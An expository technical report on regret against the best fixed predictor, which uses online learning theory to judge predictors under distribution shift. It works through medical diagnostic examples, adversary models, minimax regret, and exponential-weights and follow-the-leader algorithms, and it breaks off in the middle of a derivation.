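# Regret against the best fixed predictor as a measure of performance under distribution shift

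## What problem is regret meant to solve?

Regret is a score for a system that makes predictions one after another on data that may keep changing. It is the system's total loss over the whole run minus the total loss of the single predictor that would have done best over the same run. The measure comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory that studies data arriving in sequence and assumes little or nothing about their source. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) applies it to domain generalization, the task of using data from several sources to build a predictor that also works on new sources.

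Regret measures a predictor's losses relative to those of the best fixed predictor, because no one can promise much about the losses themselves once the data can change. This relative score has a limitation. A hospital cares whether its software is right, and the software can do nearly as well as the best fixed predictor when both are wrong.

### Risk, and the guarantee that holds when nothing changes

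Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a chest X-ray and scores the likelihood of pneumonia. A predictor is a rule $f$ that maps an input $x$, here the image, to a prediction $f(x)$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction was, given the true outcome $y$. Developers choose the loss to suit the task. It may be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between prediction and outcome. For a probability forecast, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a 30% forecast of rain has a loss of $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.2, if it rains.

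The hospital's patients follow some distribution $P$ over pairs of image and diagnosis. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on that distribution:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk directly. What the developer has is a set of $n$ past cases from a training distribution. The standard recipe is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks from a class of candidate predictors $\mathcal{F}$ the one with the lowest average loss on those cases:

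$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The test distribution is the distribution of patients on whom the hospital then uses the software. If it matches the training distribution, ERM has a good guarantee. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the simplest version: with finitely many candidates and a bounded loss, the expected risk of $\hat f$ exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/n}$. The bound holds for any $P$ and shrinks as cases accumulate, but it requires future patients to come from the same $P$ as past ones.

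### Moving the model to another hospital

Training and test data often come from different distributions, and this difference is called distribution shift. Each source of data, such as one hospital's patients, is an environment (many papers say "group" or "domain"). In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) describe what medical researchers call the Harvard-Stanford problem, in which a diagnostic tool that works where it was developed can do markedly worse elsewhere. The causes range from the batch of chemicals a laboratory uses on its specimens to local diets and genetics.

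Medical studies usually report a model's AUROC instead of its risk. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same pool and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

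Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a network could identify which hospital had produced an image more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pool. The pooled network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's patients taken separately. A good part of its 0.931 on the pool therefore probably came from recognizing the hospital, which helps predict pneumonia in the pool but is useless in Indiana.

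Newer models still have this problem. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, trained a tuberculosis detector that scored 0.999 on held-out images from its source collection and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. Removing possible near-duplicates across collections narrowed the gap but did not close it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of ten large models pretrained on tissue slides. For nine of them, investigators could identify a slide's medical center with 93–99% accuracy.

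A model can also score low in a new environment because prediction is harder there, which no developer could change. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) tested sepsis models across three collections of intensive care records. A convolutional network trained on the Swiss collection, HiRID, scored 0.610 on the American collection, eICU. The same kind of network trained on all of eICU's own training data scored only 0.702, and no architecture tested there did better than 0.703. On HiRID, the best locally trained model reached 0.767. A raw score combines the difficulty of the environment with the faults of the predictor, so a benchmark is needed to separate them.

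### Why an unrestricted shift rules out any promise

If the test distribution can be anything, no amount of training data helps. Any classifier $f$ that gives a definite yes or no can have an error rate of 100%, because the test distribution could put all its weight on one patient record $x$ with the diagnosis opposite to $f(x)$. This is true of whatever $f$ training produces, so neither a larger dataset nor a better algorithm can prevent it. A coin toss guarantees an expected error of one half, which is the best guarantee possible.

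No real hospital consists of a single perverse patient, but ruling such cases out requires an assumption about the new hospital, and any guarantee then depends on that assumption. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) observe that success under shift depends on similarities between the two distributions, and ask which assumptions about their relationship learning needs. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), strong assumptions tend to be false of real problems, and weak ones tend to have no practical consequences. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), a theoretical treatment, finds that tolerating some error does not remove the difficulty by itself, and that some structure must still connect what the learner observed to what it will face.

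Another approach is to guarantee less. Dwork and colleagues assume that some predictor in the class has low error at every observed hospital, and assume nothing about the unobserved one. The learner eliminates every predictor whose error at any observed hospital is above a threshold. It must then do about as well at the new hospital as the worst remaining predictor does there. This guarantee is useful if the observed hospitals were informative, because all the remaining predictors then do well. Otherwise, some remaining predictor may fail badly and the guarantee is very weak, which seems appropriate. Regret is also a relative guarantee, but it applies to a learner that keeps predicting and adjusting over many rounds.

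### Two objectives for a predictor chosen once

Most work on domain generalization keeps to absolute risk and restricts the environments. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of possible environments and $R_e(f)$ the risk of $f$ in environment $e$. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual objectives. One is to minimize average risk,

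$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} q_e R_e(f),$$

where the weights $q_e$ are nonnegative and sum to one. For a diagnostic tool, $q_e$ could be the chance that hospital $e$ is the next to install it. A developer who pools the records of several hospitals and runs ERM is in effect minimizing an estimate of this quantity, with each hospital's share of the records as its weight.

The other objective is to minimize worst-group risk,

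$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(f),$$

the highest risk that the predictor has in any environment on the list. Researchers call this group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Average risk requires weights and worst-group risk requires only the list. A later section compares both with regret. Either way, the developer chooses a predictor once, before seeing the new environment, and the software stays as it is.

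### Many rounds, with an update after each

Software can be updated after it is deployed. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) studies clinical software that gives each patient a probability of disease. Once the true outcome is known, the software revises the correction it applies to the underlying model's score before the next patient arrives. The analysis makes no assumptions about how the patients change over time, so it covers even shifts that the software itself causes, for instance by changing how doctors treat people.

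The general setting has $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner commits to a predictor, the data for that round arrive, and the learner incurs a loss. It may then use what it saw to choose the next predictor. A round can be a single patient, as in the clinical case. In the version that Rosenfeld and colleagues study, a round is an entire test distribution and the loss is the predictor's risk on it. Theorists usually describe the data as chosen by an adversary, because a guarantee that holds against an adversary holds for every sequence of data.

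This setting differs from the single deployment in two ways. A bad round is now one of $T$, and the information it brings can justify its loss. We are also evaluating a procedure for choosing predictors rather than a fixed predictor. A small example shows that updating does not restore an absolute guarantee, which would now apply to total loss.

### The two-environment example

There are two environments, A and B, and no inputs. The outcome is always $+1$ in A and always $-1$ in B. One can picture two laboratories whose instruments are off by one unit in opposite directions, with the learner choosing a correction. Each round the learner picks a number $b$ between $-1$ and $1$ and suffers half the squared error, which is

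$$\frac{(b-1)^2}{2}\ \text{in A}, \qquad \frac{(b+1)^2}{2}\ \text{in B}.$$

Since the outcome never varies within an environment, these losses are also the risks. The best choice for A is $b=1$, which loses nothing in A and 2 in B. The best choice for B is $b=-1$, with the numbers reversed. For a mixture in which a share $p$ of the rounds is A, the average loss is

$$p\,\frac{(b-1)^2}{2} + (1-p)\,\frac{(b+1)^2}{2}.$$

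The derivative of the average loss with respect to $b$ is $b-(2p-1)$, so the best choice is $b=2p-1$, the mean of the outcomes, and its average loss is $2p(1-p)$. For an even mixture, $p=1/2$, the best choice is $b=0$, and the loss is one half in every round.

Suppose the game now runs for $T=1000$ rounds against an adversary who sees $b$ before choosing the environment. The adversary plays A whenever $b$ is zero or below, and B otherwise. The learner loses at least one half each round, however it updates, and so at least 500 in total. A learner that plays $b=0$ throughout loses exactly 500 on any sequence of environments. No learner can therefore guarantee a lower total loss than one that ignores everything it sees. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the general point that, without a baseline, the adversarial game is the one-round game repeated, and the learner's best worst-case play is the same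 cautious predictor every round.

That is a poor verdict on learning. The total loss of 500 means quite different things depending on what the sequence turned out to be:

| Rounds in A | Rounds in B | Best single $b$ | Its total loss | Total loss of $b=0$ throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.8 | 180 | 500 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Over a thousand rounds of A, a learner that moved to $b=1$ after the first few rounds would have lost almost nothing, while the learner that stayed at zero lost 500. On the even sequence, no fixed prediction loses less than the 500 lost by staying at zero, so the same learner has zero regret against the best fixed predictor.

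Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, reaches this standard from a guessing game much like the example, with squared error and numbers between 0 and 1. If the numbers are independent draws from one fixed distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, someone who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and still expect to lose $\sigma^2 T$. No learner can expect to avoid this loss, so we subtract it and measure how fast the remainder grows. The subtracted amount is the expected loss of the best single guess. We can still subtract the best single guess's loss when the numbers follow no distribution, because some guess will always have done best in hindsight. Orabona concedes that a single guess is a less obvious comparison when the sequence is arbitrary, and that one could compare the learner with a changing series of guesses instead.

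The proposal is to assume nothing about how the data are generated and, after the run, to judge the learner against the single predictor that would have done best on the observed sequence.

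## How is regret against the best fixed predictor defined?

The definition starts with the order of play within a round, because what the learner can achieve depends on who moves first and what each side sees.

### One round, step by step

Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of predictors open to the learner, and write $b$ for one of them. In the two-environment example, $\mathcal{B}$ is the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Round $t$ has four steps:

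1. The learner commits to a predictor $b_t$, using only what earlier rounds revealed.
2. The adversary picks a loss function $f_t$, which gives every predictor in $\mathcal{B}$ a loss.
3. The learner suffers the loss $f_t(b_t)$.
4. The learner sees $f_t$ and can use it to choose $b_{t+1}$.

The function $f_t$ represents all the data in the round, which may be one patient or, in the game that Rosenfeld and colleagues study, a whole test distribution. Kakade stresses in the lecture notes *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent* that the learner sees the loss function only after deciding. A learner that saw it first could pick the best predictor for that round.

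In the fourth step the learner sees the whole loss function, including the losses of predictors it did not choose. This is realistic for a diagnostic tool, because once the doctors have the diagnosis, anyone can compute the loss a different predictor would have had on the same image. It is less realistic when a round is an entire hospital, because the developer would see a sample of its patients and could only estimate each predictor's risk. In a harder version of the problem, called the bandit setting, the learner sees only the loss of the predictor it chose.

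### The formula, and six rounds of it

After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(b_t) - \min_{b\in\mathcal{B}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(b).$$

The first sum is the total loss of the learner, which may change its predictor between rounds. The second is the total loss of a single fixed predictor, and the minimum selects the one with the lowest total. This predictor is the comparator, which nobody can identify until the last round is over.

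Suppose the environments in the running example alternate A, B, A, B, A, B, where A counts as an outcome of $+1$ and B as $-1$. The learner uses follow-the-leader, which repeats ERM on all the losses seen so far. It starts at $b=0$ because it has nothing to fit, and after that it plays the mean of the past outcomes.

| Round | Environment | $b_t$ | Loss | Learner's total | Best fixed total so far | Regret so far |
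|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | B | 1/3 | 0.89 | 3.89 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 4.39 | 2.40 | 1.99 |
| 6 | B | 1/5 | 0.72 | 5.11 | 3.00 | 2.11 |

Over the six rounds, the learner loses about 5.11. The best fixed choice, $b=0$, loses 3, so the regret is about 2.11. Nearly half of it comes from round 2, where the learner predicted $1$ after seeing a single A. Later mistakes are smaller because each new outcome moves the mean less. If the alternation continued to round 1000, the regret would be only about 4.7, or less than 0.005 per round.

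Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The regret per round, $R_T/T$, then tends to zero or below, so in the long run the learner's average loss is no worse than the comparator's. The average loss may still be high, and here it stays near one half.

### What the comparator changes

Without the second sum, the learner's score would be its total loss, and its best worst-case strategy would be to play the same cautious predictor every round. Rosenfeld and colleagues object on practical grounds that a test distribution that appears round after round is more likely to persist than to be an attack. The learner should therefore switch to the best predictor for that distribution, which worst-case total loss does not reward.

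Subtracting the comparator's loss from the learner's makes it harder for the adversary to cause high regret. The adversary can keep the learner's loss high by changing the environment often, but this also raises the comparator's loss. If it repeats one environment instead, the comparator's loss stays at zero, but the learner can adapt to that environment.

This works only if the comparator stays fixed. One that could change freely would play $1$ in every A and $-1$ in every B, and would lose nothing. Regret would then equal total loss, and an adversary that saw $b_t$ could again force a loss of at least one half per round. (Later, the report considers comparators that may change to a limited extent.)

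A second argument for using a comparator comes from averaging over all possible data. In *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) consider a forecaster who predicts a sequence of $n$ binary outcomes. Averaged over all $2^n$ possible sequences, every method is wrong exactly half the time, because this average equals the method's expected error on a series of fair coin tosses, which nobody can predict. A method that beats chance on some sequences must therefore do worse than chance on others. Choosing a comparator specifies the sequences on which the learner should do well. If the comparators are constant predictions, those are the sequences in which one outcome is much more common than the other.

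### What the adversary can see

An oblivious adversary fixes all the loss functions before the first round. It may know the learner's algorithm, but it cannot react to the learner's choices during the run. An adaptive adversary chooses each loss function after seeing the learner's earlier choices.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, put both kinds into one form. Every adversary prepares its loss functions in advance, but each function may take the learner's whole history of choices as input. An adversary is oblivious if its functions ignore everything except the current choice, so that

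$$f_t(b_1,\ldots,b_{t-1},b_t) = f_t(b'_1,\ldots,b'_{t-1},b_t)$$

for any two histories $b_1,\ldots,b_{t-1}$ and $b'_1,\ldots,b'_{t-1}$.

For a deterministic learner, an adversary that fixes the losses in advance is as hard to face as an adaptive one. If it knows the algorithm, it can compute every $b_t$ beforehand and so write down the same sequence of losses that an adaptive adversary would have produced. A regret bound that holds for every sequence also holds for the one an adaptive adversary ends up playing, even if that adversary sees $b_t$ before it chooses $f_t$.

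A randomizing learner chooses a probability distribution $q_t$ over predictors and then draws $b_t$ from it. The guarantees in Foster and Rakhlin hold against an adversary that sees $q_t$ and all the past data, but not the current draw. If the adversary also saw the draw, randomizing would not protect the learner.

Letting the adversary see the learner's earlier random draws is often harmless. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) explains why for a learner that adds random noise to the past results before refitting. If the noise is fresh each round, the distribution of the next choice depends only on past losses, which an oblivious adversary also knows. Low expected regret against oblivious adversaries then implies low regret, with high probability, against adaptive ones. This guarantee would not cover a learner that drew its noise once and kept it, because its past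 choices could reveal the noise.

The formula's meaning also becomes less clear when the adversary is adaptive. It evaluates the comparator on the losses that followed the learner's choices, but the comparator's own choices might have provoked different losses. Arora and colleagues and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) both raise this objection.

### A game in which refitting is always wrong

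Foster and Rakhlin give a small example of why a learner may need to randomize. Each outcome is 0 or 1, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. The comparators are two constant predictors, "always 0" and "always 1". The learner refits every round, so it predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far, or 0 if they are tied.

If the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, the learner is wrong in every round. In odd rounds the counts of ones and zeros are equal, so it predicts 0 and the outcome is 1. In even rounds the ones are ahead, so it predicts 1 and the outcome is 0. Over 1000 rounds the learner makes 1000 mistakes and each constant predictor makes 500, so the regret is 500. The regret per round stays at one half however long the game lasts. Predicting 1 on ties does not help, because the adversary can swap the zeros and ones.

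No other deterministic rule does better. The adversary can work out each prediction and choose the opposite outcome, so the learner makes $T$ mistakes while the better constant predictor makes at most $T/2$. This factor of two is typical. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) finds that when even the best predictor makes many mistakes, the best deterministic learner may make about twice as many, and the best randomized learner only slightly more.

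A randomized learner predicts 1 with some probability $p_t$ and draws its prediction after the adversary has committed to the outcome $y_t$. Its chance of being wrong is $|p_t-y_t|$, so its expected regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t-y_t| - \min(N_0,N_1),$$

where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of zeros and ones in the sequence. A fair coin, $p_t=1/2$, expects 500 mistakes in 1000 rounds and so has no expected regret on the alternating sequence. But it also expects 500 mistakes on a sequence of 1000 ones, where "always 1" makes none. The learner has to move $p_t$ toward the more common outcome, and do so gradually enough that the adversary cannot exploit the movement.

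The information theorist Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that this is possible. Rakhlin and Sridharan restate his result as a test of which error targets a forecaster can meet. Suppose we set a target for each sequence, equal to the share of mistakes we are willing to accept, and changing any one outcome changes the target by at most $1/n$. Some randomized method matches the targets exactly on every sequence if and only if they average one half over all sequences. If they average more, some method does at least as well as the targets on every sequence.

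One set of targets that passes the test is the share of the rarer outcome plus a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. So if 30% of a long sequence turns out to be ones, a method that meets these targets is wrong about 30% of the time. It does not need to know in advance whether one outcome will be rarer, or which one.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, describe the same game without needing an actual draw: the predictor announces the number $p_t$ and loses $|p_t-y_t|$. Randomizing thus replaces a choice between two points with a choice anywhere on the line between them, and on that line the loss is convex. (A loss is convex if a weighted average of two predictors never loses more than the same weighted average of their losses.)

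The running example already has a convex loss, so its learner can hedge without randomizing. It can play $b=0$ and lose one half for certain, instead of playing $1$ or $-1$ and risking a loss of 2. If the learner could choose only $1$ or $-1$, and broke ties toward $-1$, it would lose 2 in each of the six rounds by refitting, for a total of 12, compared with 6 for either fixed choice.

Convexity makes low regret possible, but it does not guarantee that refitting achieves it. The loss $|p-y|$ is convex, yet the best fit to the past is still exactly 0 or 1 whenever the counts differ, so refitting with the old tie rule fails as before. Squared error is curved as well as convex, which is why the refitted $b_t$ in the table settled near zero.

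### Where the measure came from

The statistician James Hannan published the idea in 1957 in a paper on playing the same game repeatedly against an opponent. *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* (Chen, 1997) describes Hannan's bound on how far a player's total risk could exceed that of the best simple strategy chosen with knowledge of how often the opponent had made each move. That strategy is the fixed choice in hindsight. Hannan's player responded to a smoothed version of the opponent's past moves. Without the smoothing, this method is follow-the-leader, which fails in the guessing game.

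Hannan had been an Army weather forecaster during the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalled searching old records for days that resembled the current one and forecasting whatever had usually come next. David Blackwell reached a related result at about the same time using a different theory. Few people knew the details of Hannan's paper, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute partly to its cryptic style, and computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s.

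In a 1965 paper, Cover used the two constant predictors as comparators. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit that paper with the first study of the smallest regret a learner can guarantee on every binary sequence. Over a large number of rounds $n$, this regret is about $0.4\sqrt{n}$, or roughly four extra mistakes in 100 rounds. Littlestone and Warmuth, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, allowed any pool of prediction algorithms as comparators. Their learner takes a weighted vote of the pool, for cases where some algorithm in it is expected to do well but it is unclear which. The
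 learner's number of mistakes is bounded in terms of the number made by the best algorithm.

The version with continuous parameters comes from *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003). In each round, the learner picks a point from a convex set before it sees that round's cost function. Gradient descent then moves the point slightly in the direction that would have lowered its cost. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarizes the main result, which is that gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues took their game for domain generalization from this line of work.

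### Regret depends on the comparison class

The comparator is the best member of a set called the comparison class, and regret can depend on which class is used. In the six rounds above, follow-the-leader had a regret of 2.11 when the class was all $b$ between $-1$ and $1$. If the class contains only $-1$ and $1$, which each have a total loss of 6, its regret on the same data is $-0.89$. The learner may choose from a set other than the comparison class. Foster and Rakhlin call a learner improper if it may use predictors outside the class.

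Regret can be negative even when the comparator is chosen from the whole interval. A learner that guessed the alternation would play $1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1$ and have zero loss, for a regret of $-3$. It can beat the comparator because only the learner is allowed to change its prediction. Zero regret can therefore be a poor result on data with a pattern.

Adding predictors to a class can only lower the comparator's loss, so regret against a larger class is never smaller. Rakhlin and Sridharan consider the two extremes for binary outcomes. If the class contains a single sequence of predictions, the learner can match it by copying it. If the class contains all $2^n$ sequences, one of them is always perfect, and no learner can guarantee an expected regret below half the number of rounds. A useful class should be small enough that a learner can keep up with its best member, but large enough that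 some member would probably predict well, because low regret against bad predictors is worth very little. Foster and Rakhlin therefore treat the class as a statement of prior knowledge about the problem.

### An objection from decision theory

Regret has also been used in the theory of one-time decisions. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage considered someone who must choose one option from a list without knowing the state of the world. For each state, the regret of an option is its loss minus the loss of the best option on the list. Savage's rule picks the option whose largest regret across states is smallest. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that under this rule the choice between two options can depend on whether the list also includes a third, even if nobody would pick it.

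The same problem can arise in the running example. Suppose the learner must use the same $b$ for 100 rounds, and the rounds will be either all A or all B.

| Fixed $b$ | Loss if all A | Loss if all B | Largest regret, class {0, 0.2} | Largest regret, class {0, 0.2, 1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 18 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 72 | 22 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | not in class | 150 |

When the options are $b=0$ and $b=0.2$, Savage's rule picks $b=0$. Adding $b=1$ makes it pick $b=0.2$, even though $b=1$ has by far the largest regret of the three. Chernoff objected that a rational preference between $0$ and $0.2$ should not change, since nothing about either option has changed.

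The reversal arises from taking each learner's largest regret over several sequences. On any single sequence, regret ranks the two learners exactly as total loss does, because the same comparator loss is subtracted from both totals. In this example, the new option lowers the comparator's loss from 32 to 0 if all the rounds are A, but leaves it at 50 if they are all B.

A good choice of class also removes the problem within the example. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the learner's set contains the best predictor for every mixture of the environments, as the interval from $-1$ to $1$ does. The total loss over any run depends only on how often each environment occurred, so the set already contains the best constant for that run. Adding more constants cannot lower the comparator's loss, so it cannot change any ranking.

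A learner with low regret against the whole interval also has low regret against any smaller class of constants. Follow-the-leader loses 0.5 in the first round of either run and nothing afterwards. Its regret is 0.5 against the whole interval and at most 0.5 against any smaller class.

The objection still partly applies when the class could grow in other ways. A developer might add predictors that use a new measurement from each patient, and this might reverse the ranking of two learners by worst-case regret. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that ERM has the best achievable worst-case regret in their game, up to a constant factor, but that result is relative to a class. Anyone who chooses between learners on that basis also has to justify the choice of class.

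## How can low regret be guaranteed on every sequence?

Several simple algorithms keep regret sublinear on every sequence. How slowly it grows depends mainly on the shape of the loss.

### The game under optimal play

Minimax regret is the regret that results when learner and adversary both play optimally:

$$V_T=\min_{b_1}\max_{f_1}\,\min_{b_2}\max_{f_2}\cdots\min_{b_T}\max_{f_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b_t)-\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b)\right].$$

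The minimums are the learner's choices and the maximums are the adversary's replies, in order of play. If the learner randomizes, a distribution $q_t$ replaces each $b_t$, and expected losses replace losses.

To compute $V_T$ we work backward from the last round. Take the two-environment example with $T=2$, and suppose the first round was A. If A comes again, the best fixed choice is $b=1$, which loses nothing, so the second round adds $(b_2-1)^2/2$ to the regret. If B comes, the best fixed choice is $b=0$, with a total loss of 1, so the second round adds $(b_2+1)^2/2-1$. The learner minimizes the larger of these two amounts by choosing $b_2=1/2$, where both equal $1/8$. The case where B came first is symmetric, so the learner should open with $b_1=0$ and lose $1/2$ either way. This gives $V_2=5/8$. Follow-the-leader would instead move to $b_2=1$ after A, and if B came next, its regret would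 be 1.5.

Over a thousand rounds this calculation is usually infeasible, so theorists bound $V_T$ from above and below. If some algorithm has regret at most $U$ on every sequence, then $V_T\le U$, and if an adversary can force every learner to have regret at least $L$, then $V_T\ge L$. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, show that the nested expression equals the smallest worst-case regret of any complete algorithm, so it is enough to analyze whole strategies.

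### Weighting a finite set of predictors

Suppose a hospital has ten diagnostic models from ten other hospitals and does not know which will suit its own patients. More generally, a learner has $N$ predictors and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them.

The problem is easy if one of the predictors never errs. Wu and colleagues compare two methods for that case. The first follows one predictor that has been right so far and switches to another when it errs. Each mistake may eliminate only one predictor, so with 1000 predictors the learner could make as many as 999 mistakes. The second takes a majority vote among all the predictors that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most nine.

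Real models all make mistakes, and a learner that eliminated each one at its first error would soon have none left. The exponential weights algorithm lowers a predictor's weight instead. Let $\ell_t(i)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the loss of predictor $i$ in round $t$, and let $L_t(i)$ be its total loss through round $t$. The learner follows predictor $i$ with probability

$$q_t(i)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},$$

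where $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. If the loss is convex, the learner can play the weighted average of the predictions and need not randomize.

The proof that this works tracks one number, the total weight before normalization, $W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$. Researchers call such a quantity a potential. It starts at $W_0=N$. Write $\bar\ell_t=\sum_i q_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$ for the learner's expected loss in round $t$. Then

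$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}\le e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. If all the predictors had the same loss, the ratio would be exactly $e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t}$. Differences among them can add at most $\eta^2/8$ to the exponent, because a random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $1/4$. So the total weight must shrink whenever the learner's expected loss is large.

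Multiplying the inequalities for all $T$ rounds gives an upper limit on the final weight. There is also a lower limit, since the total is at least the weight of the best predictor, whose total loss we call $L^*$:

$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le W_T\le N\exp\!\left(-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

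The first term is large if the learner adjusts too slowly, and the second if it reacts too strongly to each round. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes them equal, and the bound becomes

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With $N=10$ models and $T=1000$ patients, this is about 34. If each wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, the hospital expects at most 34 more errors than the best of the ten models would have made, or 0.034 per patient. The learning rate is about 0.136, so a model with ten more errors than another has about a quarter of its weight. A pool of 1000 models would raise the bound only to 59. (For an infinite class, $\ln N$ is infinite, and some other measure of size has to replace it.)

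In the guessing game where refitting made 1000 mistakes, the same algorithm has a regret bound of 18.6 for two constant predictors and 1000 rounds. On the alternating sequence, exponential weights makes about 509 mistakes in expectation, for a regret of 9. On a sequence of 1000 ones, its regret is about 10.

This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can lower $\eta$ over the rounds, but the regret bound is then larger. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) gives a bound of $1.77\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for one such method, which is about 85 for the hospital.

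### Log loss and the Bayesian mixture

If the predictors give probabilities and we score them by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the regret need not grow with $T$. Let $P_i$ be the probability that predictor $i$ gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each round's outcome. The learner starts with equal weights, updates them by Bayes' rule, and forecasts with the weighted average of the predictors' probabilities. This is exponential weights with $\eta=1$, because $e^{-\text{log loss}}$ is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome.

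By the chain rule of probability, the learner's own probability for the whole sequence is the average of the $P_i$:

$$P_{\text{learner}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i\ \ge\ \frac1N\max_i P_i.$$

Taking negative logarithms gives $R_T\le\ln N$. With ten predictors, the total regret is at most about 2.3, however many rounds there are. This bound holds even though log loss has no upper limit. If a predictor gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, its loss is infinite, but the mixture gives it no weight from then on.

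Log loss also allows an exact value for minimax regret when the predictors' probabilities do not depend on inputs that the adversary controls. A learner's forecasts amount to a probability $Q(y)$ for each possible sequence $y$, and its regret on $y$ is $\ln[\max_iP_i(y)/Q(y)]$. The probabilities $Q(y)$ must add up to one, so raising $Q$ on one sequence means lowering it on another. The best the learner can do is make $Q(y)$ proportional to $\max_iP_i(y)$, which gives the same regret on every sequence:

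$$V_T=\ln\sum_{y}\max_iP_i(y).$$

Wu and colleagues call the sum inside the logarithm the Shtarkov sum. Suppose one forecaster always gives rain an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. The formula gives $\ln 1.6$, or 0.47, for one day and 0.58 for three days. Over a long run it approaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the simple bound is nearly exact.

A similar result holds for squared error. Foster and Rakhlin note that when outcomes and predictions lie between $-1$ and $1$, the learner can always find a prediction that makes the same kind of proof work with $\eta=1/2$, so the regret is at most $2\ln N$.

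### Follow-the-leader on curved losses

The learner in the running example can choose any number between $-1$ and $1$, so it has infinitely many predictors. Follow-the-leader works here because successive leaders stay close together.

Write $F_t(b)=\sum_{s\le t}f_s(b)$ for the total loss of a fixed $b$ through round $t$. The leader $b_{t+1}$ minimizes $F_t$. The regret of follow-the-leader is then exactly

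$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[F_t(b_t)-F_t(b_{t+1})\right].$$

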